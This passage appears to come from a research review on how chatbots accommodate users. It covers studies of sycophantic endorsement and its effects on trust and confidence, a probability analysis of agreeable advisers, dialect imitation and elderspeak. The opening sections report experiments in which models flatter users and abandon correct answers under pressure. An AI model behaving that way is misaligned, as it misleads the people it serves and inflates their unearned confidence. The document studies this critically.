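Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had sided against the person asking, then read a reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or did not.

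The table shows how the people who received endorsement differed from those who did not.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about their own conflicts, but they were still substantial for one conversation. Endorsement raised people's belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale. It also affected the letters they wrote to the other person in the dispute. Cheng and colleagues found that 75 percent of participants who had not received endorsement apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50 percent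 of those who had.

People whom the chatbot endorsed also trusted it more. In the two experiments that varied only the chatbot's reply or its tone, trust in its competence was 6 to 8 percent higher and trust in its integrity 6 to 9 percent higher. People were also 13 percent more likely to want to use it again for similar questions. If they suspected the chatbot of flattering them, that suspicion did not outweigh the appeal of being told they were right.

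These results don't refute the attribution view, since nothing in the experiments suggested a selfish motive to the participants. But they make it unlikely that people become suspicious of agreement unprompted. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approving. The difference in trust could therefore come as much from criticism lowering trust as from approval raising it.

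In the first experiment, half of the replies were warm, informal and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. The tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not change the effect of endorsement on either. A developer who removes a chatbot's friendly tone but lets it agree with users as much as before should not expect them to judge their own conduct any better.

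Tone did affect one kind of trust, in that endorsement raised people's trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was warm. Read in the usual way, the regression coefficients put the gain at about 0.6 points in the neutral tone and close to zero in the warm one. Sun and Wang found a similar pattern with a different subject and different questions. A suspicion of flattery ought to damage trust in integrity, so the result makes sense. However, it only just reached statistical significance, and even if it is real, people trusted the chatbot's integrity no less after warm endorsement than after warm criticism.

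### Which chatbots people call biased

In politics, people seem to notice bias much more readily when it is against them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first stated how strongly they supported gun control, for example, and how certain they were. They then talked to a chatbot with no special instructions, one instructed to validate their beliefs or one instructed to challenge them.

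People preferred the validating chatbot to the challenging one and chose to use it more. They also saw it as unbiased and the challenging chatbot as highly biased. The challenging chatbot was biased, because the researchers had instructed it to take the other side, but the validating chatbot's instructions were equally one-sided.

People seem to have treated their own opinion as neutral and measured bias by distance from it. By that standard, a chatbot that shares the user's opinion is unbiased, so the user has no reason to look for a motive. If users judged motive impartially, they would find a chatbot that always agreed with them as suspicious as one that always disagreed.

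Short conversations with the validating chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the challenging one had the opposite effect. Rathje and colleagues traced these changes to the one-sided selection of facts, and traced people's enjoyment to the validation. This helps explain why a neutral tone did so little in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Without the praise, a chatbot that gives a gun-control supporter only the arguments for gun control may be less enjoyable, but the supporter still never reads the arguments against it.

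*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) included a less extreme comparison than a chatbot that openly takes the other side. The study used a recent model, GPT-5.4-mini, with three different sets of instructions and, as a default, with none of them. The "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, remain respectful and change its position only for good reasons. The mildly sycophantic version was told to look for reasons to agree and criticise gently, and the strongly sycophantic version was told to put agreement before accuracy.

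In one test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer to factual questions. The objective version finished with 81.9 percent correct, the default with 59.6 percent, the mildly sycophantic version with 44.7 percent and the strongly sycophantic version with 8.7 percent. All four scored between 53 and 55 percent on ordinary knowledge questions without such pressure, so the instructions had changed how readily the model yielded to pressure rather than its factual knowledge.

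Two hundred people then each talked with one of the four versions about social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.73 for the objective version and 4.26 for the default. The objective version was instructed to be respectful, but its average for respect was 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the default in respect, satisfaction or trust.

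The lack of a difference between the default and the sycophantic versions is a problem for two of the four views. The strongly sycophantic version should have done better than the default if more agreement always pleased people more, and worse if heavy agreement looked like ingratiation. The default may already have given people all the agreement they wanted, since it matched users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time in one test where 50 percent would be neutral. The discussions also averaged fewer than four exchanges, which may have been too few for people to become suspicious.

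It is uncertain why people disliked the objective version. Its instructions changed its tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have objected to the way it disagreed. Models retrained to sound warm present the same problem, because changing their tone also changed how often they agreed. The discussions were also about policy, while the accuracy scores came from separate factual questions, so participants never had to choose between accuracy and agreeableness. Participants' confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 percent of those with the default, and some people may have disliked the objective version for that reason.

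### People reading someone else's conversation

Research on ingratiation suggests that onlookers would be harder on a flattering chatbot than the person it flatters is. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of onlookers, in which 877 people each read a conversation between a chatbot and another user and answered questions about the chatbot. The researchers used the answers to build a scale of eight questions in three groups.

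The questions on uncritical agreement ask whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and failed to question it. Those on obsequiousness ask about excessive flattery, eagerness to please and attempts to win the user's favor. The last two questions ask whether the chatbot seemed enthusiastic and excited. In the second and third studies, some chatbots were told to agree with the user and flatter them, and others were told to challenge the user. The onlookers gave the flattering chatbots higher scores on all three sets of questions.

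Onlookers can therefore notice sycophancy, at least when researchers make it obvious. They didn't object to every form of it. Those who saw more excitement in a chatbot tended to judge it favourably in other ways, while those who saw more obsequiousness tended to judge it unfavourably. The results for uncritical agreement were mixed.

This pattern fits the attribution view quite well, because unfavourable judgements were associated with an apparent motive, ingratiation, rather than with agreement itself. However, the evidence is correlational, and people who disliked the chatbot for some other reason might have been quicker to call it a flatterer.

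The same onlookers tended to describe the more sycophantic chatbots as more empathetic. A designer who wants a chatbot to seem empathetic without flattering users may find that users don't separate the two as clearly as the questionnaire does.

Rehani and colleagues did not collect ratings from the people in the conversations, so their results can't show whether onlookers are harsher than participants. Cheng and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison. People who imagined themselves in a written dispute were somewhat less directly involved with the chatbot than those who discussed their own conflicts. Endorsement raised trust in the chatbot's competence by nearly the same amount in both groups, 0.47 and 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. But the first group was supposed to take the user's side, which a real onlooker has no reason to do.

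In a more direct test, the user and a stranger would answer the eight questions about the same conversation. If the attribution view is right, they should give similar scores for uncritical agreement, which is mostly visible in the text, but the stranger should rate the chatbot higher on obsequiousness. If the stranger rated it higher on both, the user might have failed to notice how much the chatbot agreed.

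### How much an agreement is worth

A chatbot's perceived credibility is how much users believe it, and its deserved credibility is how much its answers depend on the truth. Users may be right to trust an agreeable chatbot more, but they are mistaken if it would have agreed with them whether or not they were correct.

Suppose the tenant's claim is as likely to be true as false. One adviser agrees with 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. Given 100 claims of each kind, it agrees with 120, of which 90 are true. When it agrees, the chance that the tenant is right therefore rises from 50 to 75 percent.

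A more agreeable adviser agrees with 95 percent of true claims and 85 percent of false ones, so its agreement raises the chance that a claim is true to only about 53 percent. Disagreement is also informative, as the table shows.

| | Discriminating adviser | Agreeable adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with true claims | 90% | 95% |
| Agrees with false claims | 30% | 85% |
| Chance the claim is true if the adviser agrees | 75% | 53% |
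| Chance the claim is true if the adviser disagrees | 12.5% | 25% |

The agreeable adviser still has some use. It rarely disagrees, but when it does, the chance that the tenant is right falls by half. A tenant who enjoys its agreement but dismisses its objections is ignoring the more informative part of its advice.

If the tenant mistakes the agreeable adviser for the discriminating one, they will be 75 percent sure when they should be 53 percent sure. The extra 22 points of confidence are unearned, even if the adviser is always sincere, because they come from how often the adviser agrees with false claims. Perceived authenticity is therefore a poor guide to how much an agreement should count as evidence. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the chatbot that left out half of the evidence without saying so scored 4.09 for authenticity, slightly above every other version.

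Cheng and colleagues' figures give a rough upper limit on how much a real chatbot's endorsement should raise a person's confidence. The models endorsed 51 percent of the actions that Reddit users had condemned. Suppose that a person in a dispute is equally likely to be right or wrong, and that a model endorses every justified action. Out of 100 justified and 100 unjustified actions, it would endorse 151, of which 100 would be justified. Its endorsement would therefore raise the chance that the person was right from 50 percent to at most 66 percent. This calculation treats the Reddit verdicts as correct and covers only replies that took a side, but it suggests that people who became much surer of themselves were more confident than the evidence justified.

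If a chatbot would agree with anything, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of asking whether movies are getting longer, "or is it just me?", and then asking whether they are getting shorter. A chatbot is likely to answer yes to both, but someone who asked only one of the questions would still feel that they had learned something about movies.

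People who take such replies at face value may also act on them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, also from 2026, describes the danger as following the model "down a rabbit hole", where the user concludes that the right action is even further in the direction they were already leaning.

Asking repeatedly makes the error worse. If the tenant thinks each agreement comes from the discriminating adviser and counts it as independent evidence, three agreements will raise their confidence from 50 to 96 percent. Three independent agreements from the agreeable adviser would justify only about 58 percent. Even 58 percent is too high when the same chatbot answers the same question each time, because a chatbot that was wrong the first time will probably be wrong again for the same reason.

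### Whether knowing about sycophancy protects people

A user who knew the agreeable adviser's rates could correct for them and stop at 53 percent. Most users know at most that chatbots tend to flatter people, and how much that knowledge helps is uncertain.

In their second experiment, which did not test a warning, Cheng and colleagues told some of the 801 participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. AI had written all of the replies. Participants who thought AI wrote the reply trusted it less and rated its quality lower, but endorsement affected their judgement of the dispute just as much.

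Users can distrust a chatbot that mirrors them and still be influenced by it, which complicates any test of whether they penalise mirroring. A tenant might call the chatbot a flatterer, rate it low on trust and still be less willing to compromise with the landlord after talking to it. Research on insincere compliments between people has found a similar effect. An experimenter who measured only trust would wrongly conclude that the flattery had not influenced the tenant.

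How much participants used AI did not significantly change the effect of endorsement on their trust either. The effect was stronger among those who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A warning might work by weakening that impression, but the experiment can't show that it would, because people who saw the adviser as objective may have differed from the others in other ways.

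People can also know about sycophancy in general and not suspect it in their own conversations. The man who thought he had been making good points had considered whether the chatbot was programmed to agree, and rejected the idea. Another participant in the same group did not mind an AI changing its position if the user's arguments were "credible and valid". That rule is sensible, but most people think their own arguments are valid, so applying it rarely makes them suspicious.

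UNU's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes a mathematical model with a more pessimistic conclusion. In it, a user suggests an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, until the user is nearly certain of something false. According to the article, this happens however sceptical the user is at first. That seems too strong in general. A user who knew that the chatbot agreed equally often with true and false ideas would learn nothing from its agreement and should not become more confident. For confidence to grow, the user has to overestimate how much the agreement tells them, or the chatbot has to supply selected facts that are persuasive in themselves. The second possibility is harder to guard against, because a selection of true facts can still mislead.

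Cheng and colleagues suggest teaching people about sycophancy or adding cues that reveal it, borrowing from misinformation research that prepares people for misleading claims. To test this, researchers could tell half of the participants beforehand that chatbots often side with people whom others consider in the wrong. They should then measure willingness to apologise as well as trust. They would also need a group whose chatbot gave sound advice, because a warning that made people distrust all advice equally would not have taught them to recognise flattery.

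Users may learn more by testing a chatbot than by being wary of it. Naveed and Fain gave their four versions 1,591 pairs of stories, each pair describing one conflict from opposite sides. The default version cleared both people of blame in 24.6 percent of the pairs, and the strongly sycophantic one did so in 62.7 percent. The tenant can run the same test by starting a new conversation and asking about the deposit as the landlord. If the chatbot then sides with the landlord, its earlier agreement is weak evidence that the tenant is right, however sincere it sounded.

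## What happens when a chatbot imitates the user's dialect or slang

Many people who write casually online use "ngl" and leave out apostrophes, as the tenant does, so a chatbot that copies these habits hardly claims to belong to a particular group. Dialect is more sensitive because it often shows where speakers come from and who they grew up with. If matching a user's style can go too far, this should be clearest when a chatbot adopts the dialect of a community it can't belong to.

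Much of the research concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation that many Black Americans speak. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "She be working late", where "be" means she regularly works late. Researchers have also studied queer slang, which differs from standard English mainly in its words and phrases.

### People who heard their own variety from an agent

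In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues tested whether people rely more on an AI agent that uses their own dialect or slang. They recruited 498 Black Americans who often used African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ Americans who often used queer slang. Each person watched two short videos and answered ten hard questions about each, such as what colour a woman's watch was. The agent offered help in standard English for one video and in the person's own dialect or slang for the other.

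Participants saw only the beginning of the agent's answer, such as "Of course, I think it's..." or "Fa sho, I feel like it's...". They then chose whether to use its response or work out the answer themselves. The results cover the 399 AAE speakers and 406 users of queer slang who thought one agent definitely used their variety and the other didn't use it at all. The effect sizes in brackets are Cohen's d.

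| Measure | AAE speakers | Users of queer slang |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the standard agent | 72.0% of questions | 71.2% of questions |
| Relied on the agent using their variety | 68.4% of questions | 68.7% of questions |
| Trust | Higher for standard (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher for standard (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower for standard (0.22) | Lower for standard (0.25) |
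| Social presence (feeling connected to the agent) | No significant difference | Higher for slang (0.23) |
| Preferred the standard agent | 70% | About half |

The AAE speakers clearly preferred standard English, but they relied on the AAE agent only about 3.5 percentage points less often. According to the paper's abstract, both groups relied more on the standard agent, but the difference for queer slang was not statistically significant (p = .085). The two drops were also similar in size, so there is little evidence in the study that the groups differed in reliance. They differed much more in which agent they preferred.

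Some of that difference may come from how the researchers used GPT-4 to translate the agents' standard phrases into each variety. For the queer slang agent, only the greeting changed, often to something more complimentary. "Hi there" became "Hi diva", and "Hello there" became "Hello superstar". For the AAE agent, expressions of confidence also changed. "I'm fairly certain it's" became "kinda certain it's", and "I'd be happy to help you with that" became "I'm wit it". The queer slang agent therefore gave users extra compliments, while the AAE agent was less courteous and perhaps sounded less certain.

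Basoah and colleagues also point out that many people grow up speaking AAE with their families, whereas most people who use queer slang pick it up later. A chatbot's imitation of the language someone speaks with their parents may feel more intrusive than its imitation of slang they learned from friends. But because the scripts differed so much, the experiment can't show how much of the result comes from differences between the groups.

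Neither agent converged in the theory's sense, because the participants never wrote to it. They read questions in standard English and clicked buttons. Opening with "Fa sho" before the user has typed anything relies on a guess about who the user is, and people may resent the guess as much as the language. They might react better to a chatbot that picked up dialect from their own messages.

### Dialect in text and in speech

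Finch and colleagues took 100 ready-made dialogues from settings such as customer service, healthcare and companionship, and had three language models rewrite the chatbot's turns with a low, medium or high amount of African American English (AAE). Twelve university students who had grown up around AAE and still used it often rated the results.

The students rated the standard version best overall, by an especially wide margin for trustworthiness and for how well the chatbot suited its role. Ratings generally fell as the written replies used more dialect.

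In speech, however, an African American accent helped. Eight students rated spoken versions of the dialogues, and the most successful version combined a synthetic African American voice with standard wording. The students found it easier to communicate with, more like themselves and better suited to its role than a standard American voice. A little dialect in the wording still made the chatbot seem warmer than the standard version, but a lot of dialect again did badly. The result is promising but needs repeating, because the gains were modest and the group was very small.

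The result contrasts with Giles and Smith's experiment, in which pronunciation made full convergence seem patronizing. This may be partly because every voice has some accent, so an African American one need not sound like an impression. In text, a model can show an accent only by changing the spelling, which can easily look like ridicule. The written versions with the most dialect averaged more than three such spellings per turn, and Finch and colleagues think these made the dialect seem exaggerated and offensive.

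The students rated conversations they weren't part of. The users in those conversations kept to standard English, and in the spoken versions they also had a standard American voice. When the chatbot switched to AAE, its speech therefore became more like the student's but less like the user's. A doctor could seem out of place simply for answering a standard English speaker in AAE.

### Poor imitation, lack of permission or the wrong occasion

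One explanation for these results is that the imitation is inaccurate. A participant in the two-agent experiment wrote that the AAE agent "sounds like a joke and not natural". The students who rated the written dialogues noticed that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the instructions called for a middle-aged woman.

A model can also get a dialect's grammar right and still produce stereotypes. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the African American English models wrote tended to contain stereotypes about Black Americans' upbringings, presented in an extremely positive tone that made the text melodramatic.

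The best evidence against this explanation comes from Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*. They gave three models examples of African American English (AAE) and had the models continue passages from interviews with Black Americans and from Twitter posts. Then 228 Black Americans rated these continuations and the real ones without knowing which were which. On a scale from −2 to 2 for sounding like something a Black American would say, GPT-4o mini's interview continuations scored 1.01 and the real ones scored 0.39.

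The raters mostly didn't think the models were mocking anyone. The clearest exception was Llama 3's imitation of Twitter posts, which scored 0.14 for mockery, compared with −0.79 for the real posts. In the interview material, GPT-4o mini scored 1.18 for containing features of AAE, while the real speech scored 0.18. Sandoval and colleagues mostly treat the high scores as a success, but concede that some speakers might find this much dialect excessive. In the theory's terms, the model may have been hyperconverging, or using the dialect more heavily than its speakers do.

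Some of the complaints were probably about content, which a model could get wrong even with perfect grammar. In one passage, an interviewee was talking about a school and a rental house. Llama 3's continuation was about tough neighbourhoods, struggle and plans to build an empire, and a rater agreed as strongly as the scale allowed that it sounded like someone making fun of Black Americans.

The students thought the low- and medium-dialect versions were grammatical and kept the original meaning, yet still rated them below the standard English version. Inaccuracy therefore explains the failure of heavy dialect better than it explains the preference for standard English.

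Another explanation is that users dislike even accurate imitation because they feel the chatbot has no right to use the dialect. Basoah and colleagues argue that people use a group's language partly to identify with the group, which a language model can't do. One participant disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". If so, more accurate imitation would not help, and might seem more presumptuous.

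Some people do have this objection, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern very well. The researchers classed 26 comments about the queer slang agent as complaints of disrespect, compared with only 7 about the AAE agent, yet the AAE speakers were the ones who preferred standard English. The result for speech doesn't fit this explanation well either. Using a synthetic African American voice is at least as bold a claim to group membership as writing "fa sho", but the students liked the voice.

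The third possibility is that people expect a source of information to use standard English. When AAE speakers explained their preference, they most often said that the standard agent was easy to understand (78 comments) and formal (58). They called the AAE agent unnatural in only 17 comments. That expectation would also explain why dialect hurt the written chatbots most in trustworthiness and fit with their role.

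Which dialect people prefer from a chatbot changes with the setting, as this explanation predicts. Sandoval and colleagues surveyed 104 Black Americans about seven uses of AI. Respondents tended to want standard English for formal tasks such as completing emails, and were more open to African American English in casual ones such as completing text messages.

Casualness may be a bigger problem than dialect. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several English dialects compared pairs of replies and chose the one that better showed how a model should answer in their dialect. In their comments, they described some features as natural in a user's message but too colloquial for an assistant, and favoured a more formal version of the same dialect. An AAE agent that began with "Fa sho" was using both dialect and a casual tone, so a comparison with "Of course" can't show whether people disliked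 the dialect or the casualness.

The expectation of standard English probably explains the average result best, although the other two explanations help explain why some people felt mocked. To separate the three, an experimenter could have AAE speakers write the dialect replies, to ensure accuracy, and tell half of the participants that an AI wrote them. Some participants would receive answers to factual questions, and others would receive casual conversation. If people objected only when they thought an AI was using the dialect, the likely reason would be that an AI has no claim to it. If they objected mainly to dialect in factual answers, regardless of who they thought wrote them, the occasion would matter more.

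### Who has to adjust

A chatbot that understands and writes only standard English makes speakers of other varieties do all the adjusting. According to accommodation theory, the side with less power usually does the adjusting. Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which commercial speech recognition systems had an error rate of 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. They also cite research in which speakers of African American English changed how they talked so that machines would understand them, and found this frustrating and alienating.

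In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use AI writing tools. The tools failed to recognise common names and expressions, and the participants found the corrections hurtful. Many still valued the tools for making their writing sound more professional, but were uneasy when the tools tried to imitate African American English.

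Language models may change a user's dialect without offering a correction. In an example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), five of six models preferred to continue a passage that begins "But I ain't doing no dishes" with "I'm going to stay in my room" rather than "Imma stay in my room". This is surprising if models simply continue in the style of the preceding text. A user who asks a chatbot to finish a message may therefore get one that no longer sounds like them.

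Misunderstanding a dialect can have more serious consequences outside computing. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites evidence that schools routinely assess children who speak AAE against mainstream norms, and that court reporters transcribe AAE far less accurately than their certification requires. A chatbot that misreads a tenant's account of a dispute could cause similar harm, even if its reply were polite.

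Speakers of other languages can also end up adapting to a chatbot when it accommodates them poorly. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a participant who thought a chatbot's Mongolian was unnatural and switched to English to improve the conversation, though this is only one person's experience.

Developers should be somewhat cautious about using the preference for standard English as a guide to design. One participant thought the AAE agent sounded as if it didn't "know how to speak proper English", which repeats an old prejudice about the dialect. People have also spent decades using technology that uses only the standard variety. Finch and colleagues suggest that preferences might change as people meet systems that use other varieties. If developers never offer dialect because users expect standard English, those expectations are unlikely to change.

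### What a chatbot should do by default

The strongest complaints about technology built only for the standard language concern how it reads and edits dialect. Developers can fix these problems without making a chatbot speak dialect. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke et al., 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages. Respondents were more in favour of tools that accept dialect, especially spoken dialect, than of tools that produce it. The products were hypothetical, but the result supports designing chatbots to understand dialect without imitating it by default.

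Suppose a tenant in Glasgow writes, "ma landlord willnae gie me ma deposit back". The chatbot could reply, "He can take off what it costs to repaint, but he has to give you the rest." This matches the tenant's brevity and plain vocabulary without imitating the tenant's dialect or requiring the tenant to rephrase the question. If the tenant then wants help finishing a text to a friend, the chatbot should keep "willnae" unless the tenant asks for standard English.

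Some of the people Sandoval and colleagues surveyed wanted a chatbot to detect their dialect and switch to it automatically, particularly for text messages. But in most of the settings, more people wanted either standard English or an option to switch between it and the dialect. Automatic switching also requires the chatbot to guess who the user is. Queer slang has borrowed heavily from AAE, so a chatbot could easily attribute a message to the wrong group. The 13 people Basoah and colleagues interviewed were already suspicious of the assumptions behind a tool's attempts at AAE.

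An unwanted imitation of dialect is harder for a user to correct than an unwanted standard reply. A user who would prefer dialect can ask for it, provided the chatbot makes the option easy to find, but a user who feels mocked by an unrequested imitation has already been insulted by the time they can tell the chatbot to stop.

If a user asks for dialect, the chatbot should probably start with a small amount and avoid respelling words to show an accent, since heavy dialect did worst in both text and speech. It could also ask whether the user wants a formal or casual version. The request makes it fairly clear that this user welcomes the imitation, but the imitation may still be inaccurate, and other speakers of the dialect may dislike it if the user shows it to them.

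## Talking down: elderspeak and condescending simplification by chatbots

A chatbot can insult a user without imitating anything the user wrote. Suppose a tenant mentions being 78 and asks about a deposit in one clear, well-punctuated sentence. The chatbot could reply, "Don't you worry, dear. Let's take this one little step at a time, shall we?" The tenant's age is the only thing in the message that could have prompted this.

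Elderspeak is simplified, slowed or overly affectionate speech that people use with older adults because they assume the listener is incapable. *Understanding Elderspeak* (Shaw and Gordon, 2021) reviews 83 articles and describes it as baby talk aimed at the wrong listener. Most of the research concerns nurses, care assistants and younger relatives. This research is useful for judging chatbots because it separates adjustments that help people understand from those that mainly make them feel belittled.

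### Adjusting to a stereotype

In 1981, Linnda Caporael reported that 22 percent of what nursing home staff said to residents contained some form of baby talk. Three-quarters of that baby talk was indistinguishable from speech to two-year-olds. Giles and colleagues add that some nurses used it regardless of residents' abilities. Residents who could manage for themselves found it demeaning and irritating, while much less able residents found it nurturing.

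The nurses were adjusting to a stereotype of old people, much as the speakers in the 1982 experiment on status adjusted to stereotypes of each other. If a retired solicitor of 78 writes long, exact sentences and a chatbot answers in short, childish ones, their styles will differ more than if it had sent its standard paragraph. A low similarity score therefore doesn't show that a chatbot has treated the user as an equal.

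Susan Kemper, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, tested whether elderspeak is a response to signs of confusion by having young speakers give older listeners directions on a map. According to the University of Kansas' *Elderspeak*, which Kemper helped to write, the listeners showed no sign of difficulty and never interrupted to ask for help. The young speakers consistently used elderspeak anyway, so their partners' age seems to have been enough to prompt it.

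In 1988, Coupland, Coupland, Giles and Henwood distinguished several forms of over-accommodation to older people. In sensory over-accommodation, the speaker thinks the listener has a disability, such as poor hearing, and adjusts more than the disability requires. In dependency over-accommodation, the speaker takes control of the conversation because the listener relies on them, as when a carer gives a resident orders instead of choices. In intergroup over-accommodation, the speaker treats the listener as a typical old person and adjusts to that stereotype.

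Chatbots could make the same mistakes. A blind user who mentions a screen reader may want a table turned into sentences, but doesn't need shorter words. A chatbot might start giving instructions to a user who has asked for a lot of help, when it would give another user options. The 78-year-old tenant got the intergroup kind, since nothing suggested a disability or a need for care.

### How elderspeak can seem to confirm the stereotype

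In 1986, Ryan, Giles, Bartolucci and Henwood described how condescending speech to older people can sustain itself, a pattern researchers call the communication predicament of aging.

1. A younger person notices a sign of age, such as white hair or a wheelchair.
2. The sign brings to mind a stereotype of old people as incompetent and dependent.
3. The younger person simplifies their language and exaggerates their delivery.
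4. The older person has fewer chances to say anything interesting, and may lose confidence or start to avoid such conversations.
5. The older person now seems hesitant or withdrawn, which looks like evidence for the stereotype, and the younger person simplifies again.

Kemper's map studies support the link between simplified speech and lower confidence. Older listeners followed directions better from young speakers, who used elderspeak, than from speakers their own age, who didn't. Yet they reported trouble communicating only with the young speakers. When pairs repeated the task, the young speakers' speech became slower, simpler and more repetitive. The older listeners performed about the same but rated the communication as worse.

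Bystanders may also wrongly think less of an older person because of how someone else speaks to them. In *Evaluations of elderspeak in a caregiving context*, Balsis and Carpenter asked 188 observers about people who used elderspeak and people who received it. The observers thought less of both.

The evidence for the later steps is weaker. Shaw and Gordon cite a study of American and Thai older adults in which those who experienced more over-accommodation from younger people reported lower self-esteem, but the relationship was statistically significant only for the Americans. People who already lack confidence may also attract more elderspeak or notice it more. Short tasks and questionnaires can't show that years of elderspeak reduce a capable person's abilities.

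A chatbot would have fewer signs of age to react to, perhaps only a stated age or a mention of grandchildren. But it could still start a similar cycle. If a childish reply led the tenant to send shorter and vaguer messages, the chatbot might simplify further in response. A chatbot that stores details about its users could also carry the assumption into the next conversation.

The tenant can escape elderspeak more easily than a nursing home resident, though, by telling the chatbot to stop or starting a new conversation without mentioning an age. A resident who needs help with a bath must keep dealing with the person who gives it.

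### What elderspeak consists of

Shaw and Gordon sort the features of elderspeak by whether the speaker seems to want to show care, exert control or be understood. The table lists the main features.

| Feature | Example | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|
| Pet names | "sweetie", "dear" | Care |
| "We" in place of "you" | "We need our tablet now" | Care |
| Childish words | "owie" for a pain | Care |
| Minimizing words | "just a little pill" | Care |
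| Exaggerated praise | "Good job!" for lifting an arm | Care |
| High or sing-song pitch | | Care |
| Questions that expect one answer | "You're ready for breakfast, aren't you?" | Control |
| Commands | "Take your dress off" | Control |
| Requests on the speaker's behalf | "Stand up for me" | Control |
| Short words and simple sentences | "Sit here. Lunch is soon." | Comprehension |
| Very slow, loud or over-pronounced speech | | Comprehension |

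Some features of elderspeak are common. In recordings of 80 interactions between staff and residents in American nursing homes, staff used "we" for "you" in 69 percent, pet names in 53 percent, and questions worded to invite a particular answer in almost half. But individual carers differ widely in how much they use it. In one study of carers bathing residents with dementia, elderspeak made up from 4 to 99 percent of what the carers said, so carers can evidently do the same job with hardly any of it.

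Mary Lee Hummert and Ellen Ryan argued in 1996 that patronizing talk varies separately in how much care and how much control it expresses. "Stand up now" is high in control and low in care. "Stand up a minute, would you, sweetie?" gives the same order but softens it with affection. If a developer removed only the affection from a condescending chatbot, it might then sound bossy.

Text can be condescending even without pitch or volume. In many experiments, people read scripts in which carers used pet names, "we" and phrases such as "now, now". The readers rated these carers as less respectful, less competent and even less warm than carers who spoke normally.

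In studies that had both young and older adults read elderspeak, the young adults generally found it more patronizing. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot talks down to 80-year-olds should therefore ask people of about that age, because younger raters may object to things that older users don't mind.

Older people object to most forms of elderspeak. In *Do Older Adults Appraise Elderspeak Communication as Patronizing or Respectful in Hospital Dementia Care?*, Shaw, Ward and Weimar (2023) had 31 older adults listen to 41 clips of nursing staff caring for hospital patients with dementia. On a scale from 1 to 5, clips without elderspeak averaged 1.7 for sounding patronizing, and clips with it averaged between 2.1 and 2.9, depending on the feature. Ten of the eleven features made staff sound significantly more patronizing and less respectful. The exception was exaggerated praise,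 which had this effect only when the speaker also used an exaggerated tone of voice.

García (2026) argues in *The two faces of elderspeak* that condescension comes from several cues together rather than from any one of them. The result for praise fits this well, and resembles Sun and Wang's finding that participants became suspicious of a chatbot that both agreed with them and complimented them. But most of the features in the clips lowered the ratings without an exaggerated tone, and adding that tone to short words made them sound less patronizing. The clips came from real care, so they may have differed in other ways too. Combinations probably matter, but the claim that one cue is never enough seems too strong, since a single "sweetie" from a bank's chatbot would annoy many people.

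### Which simplifications help

Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden (1999) tried to find out which parts of elderspeak are worth keeping. In earlier studies, young speakers had adjusted their speech however they liked, so several changes occurred at once and nobody could tell which had helped. Kemper and Harden varied the changes separately while older adults followed directions.

In the first experiment, some listeners heard neutral speech. Others heard speech with simpler grammar, more explanation, or both. The added explanation repeated or expanded the instructions and checked that the listener had understood. Each change improved comprehension by itself, but combining them brought no further improvement.

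Their second experiment tested simpler grammar and an exaggerated delivery with high pitch, slow speech, drawn-out vowels and pauses before the important directions. Simpler grammar helped again, but the exaggerated delivery did not, and the benefit of simpler grammar disappeared when speakers used both.

Exaggerated delivery can also be stressful. In a later experiment by Hehman and Bugental, older adults who heard instructions in a high, loud, slow voice did worse at arranging blocks into a design. They were also the only group whose cortisol, a stress hormone, rose after the task.

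Other researchers have found that older adults remember more when a speaker stresses the important words. Shaw and Gordon think this is compatible with Kemper and Harden's results, because the speech in those studies was careful and not exaggerated. Ordinary emphasis helps people pick out what matters, while a sing-song voice presumably makes it harder. The exact boundary between the two is difficult to define.

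Shaw and Gordon conclude that reducing grammatical complexity makes sentences easier to follow, while shortening them without making them less complex does little or nothing. "The tablet that the doctor you saw prescribed works" is short but awkward. "You saw a doctor. She prescribed a tablet. It works" is one word longer and much easier to follow. The University of Kansas similarly recommends breaking a complicated idea into a chain of simple sentences and repeating the main point in other words.

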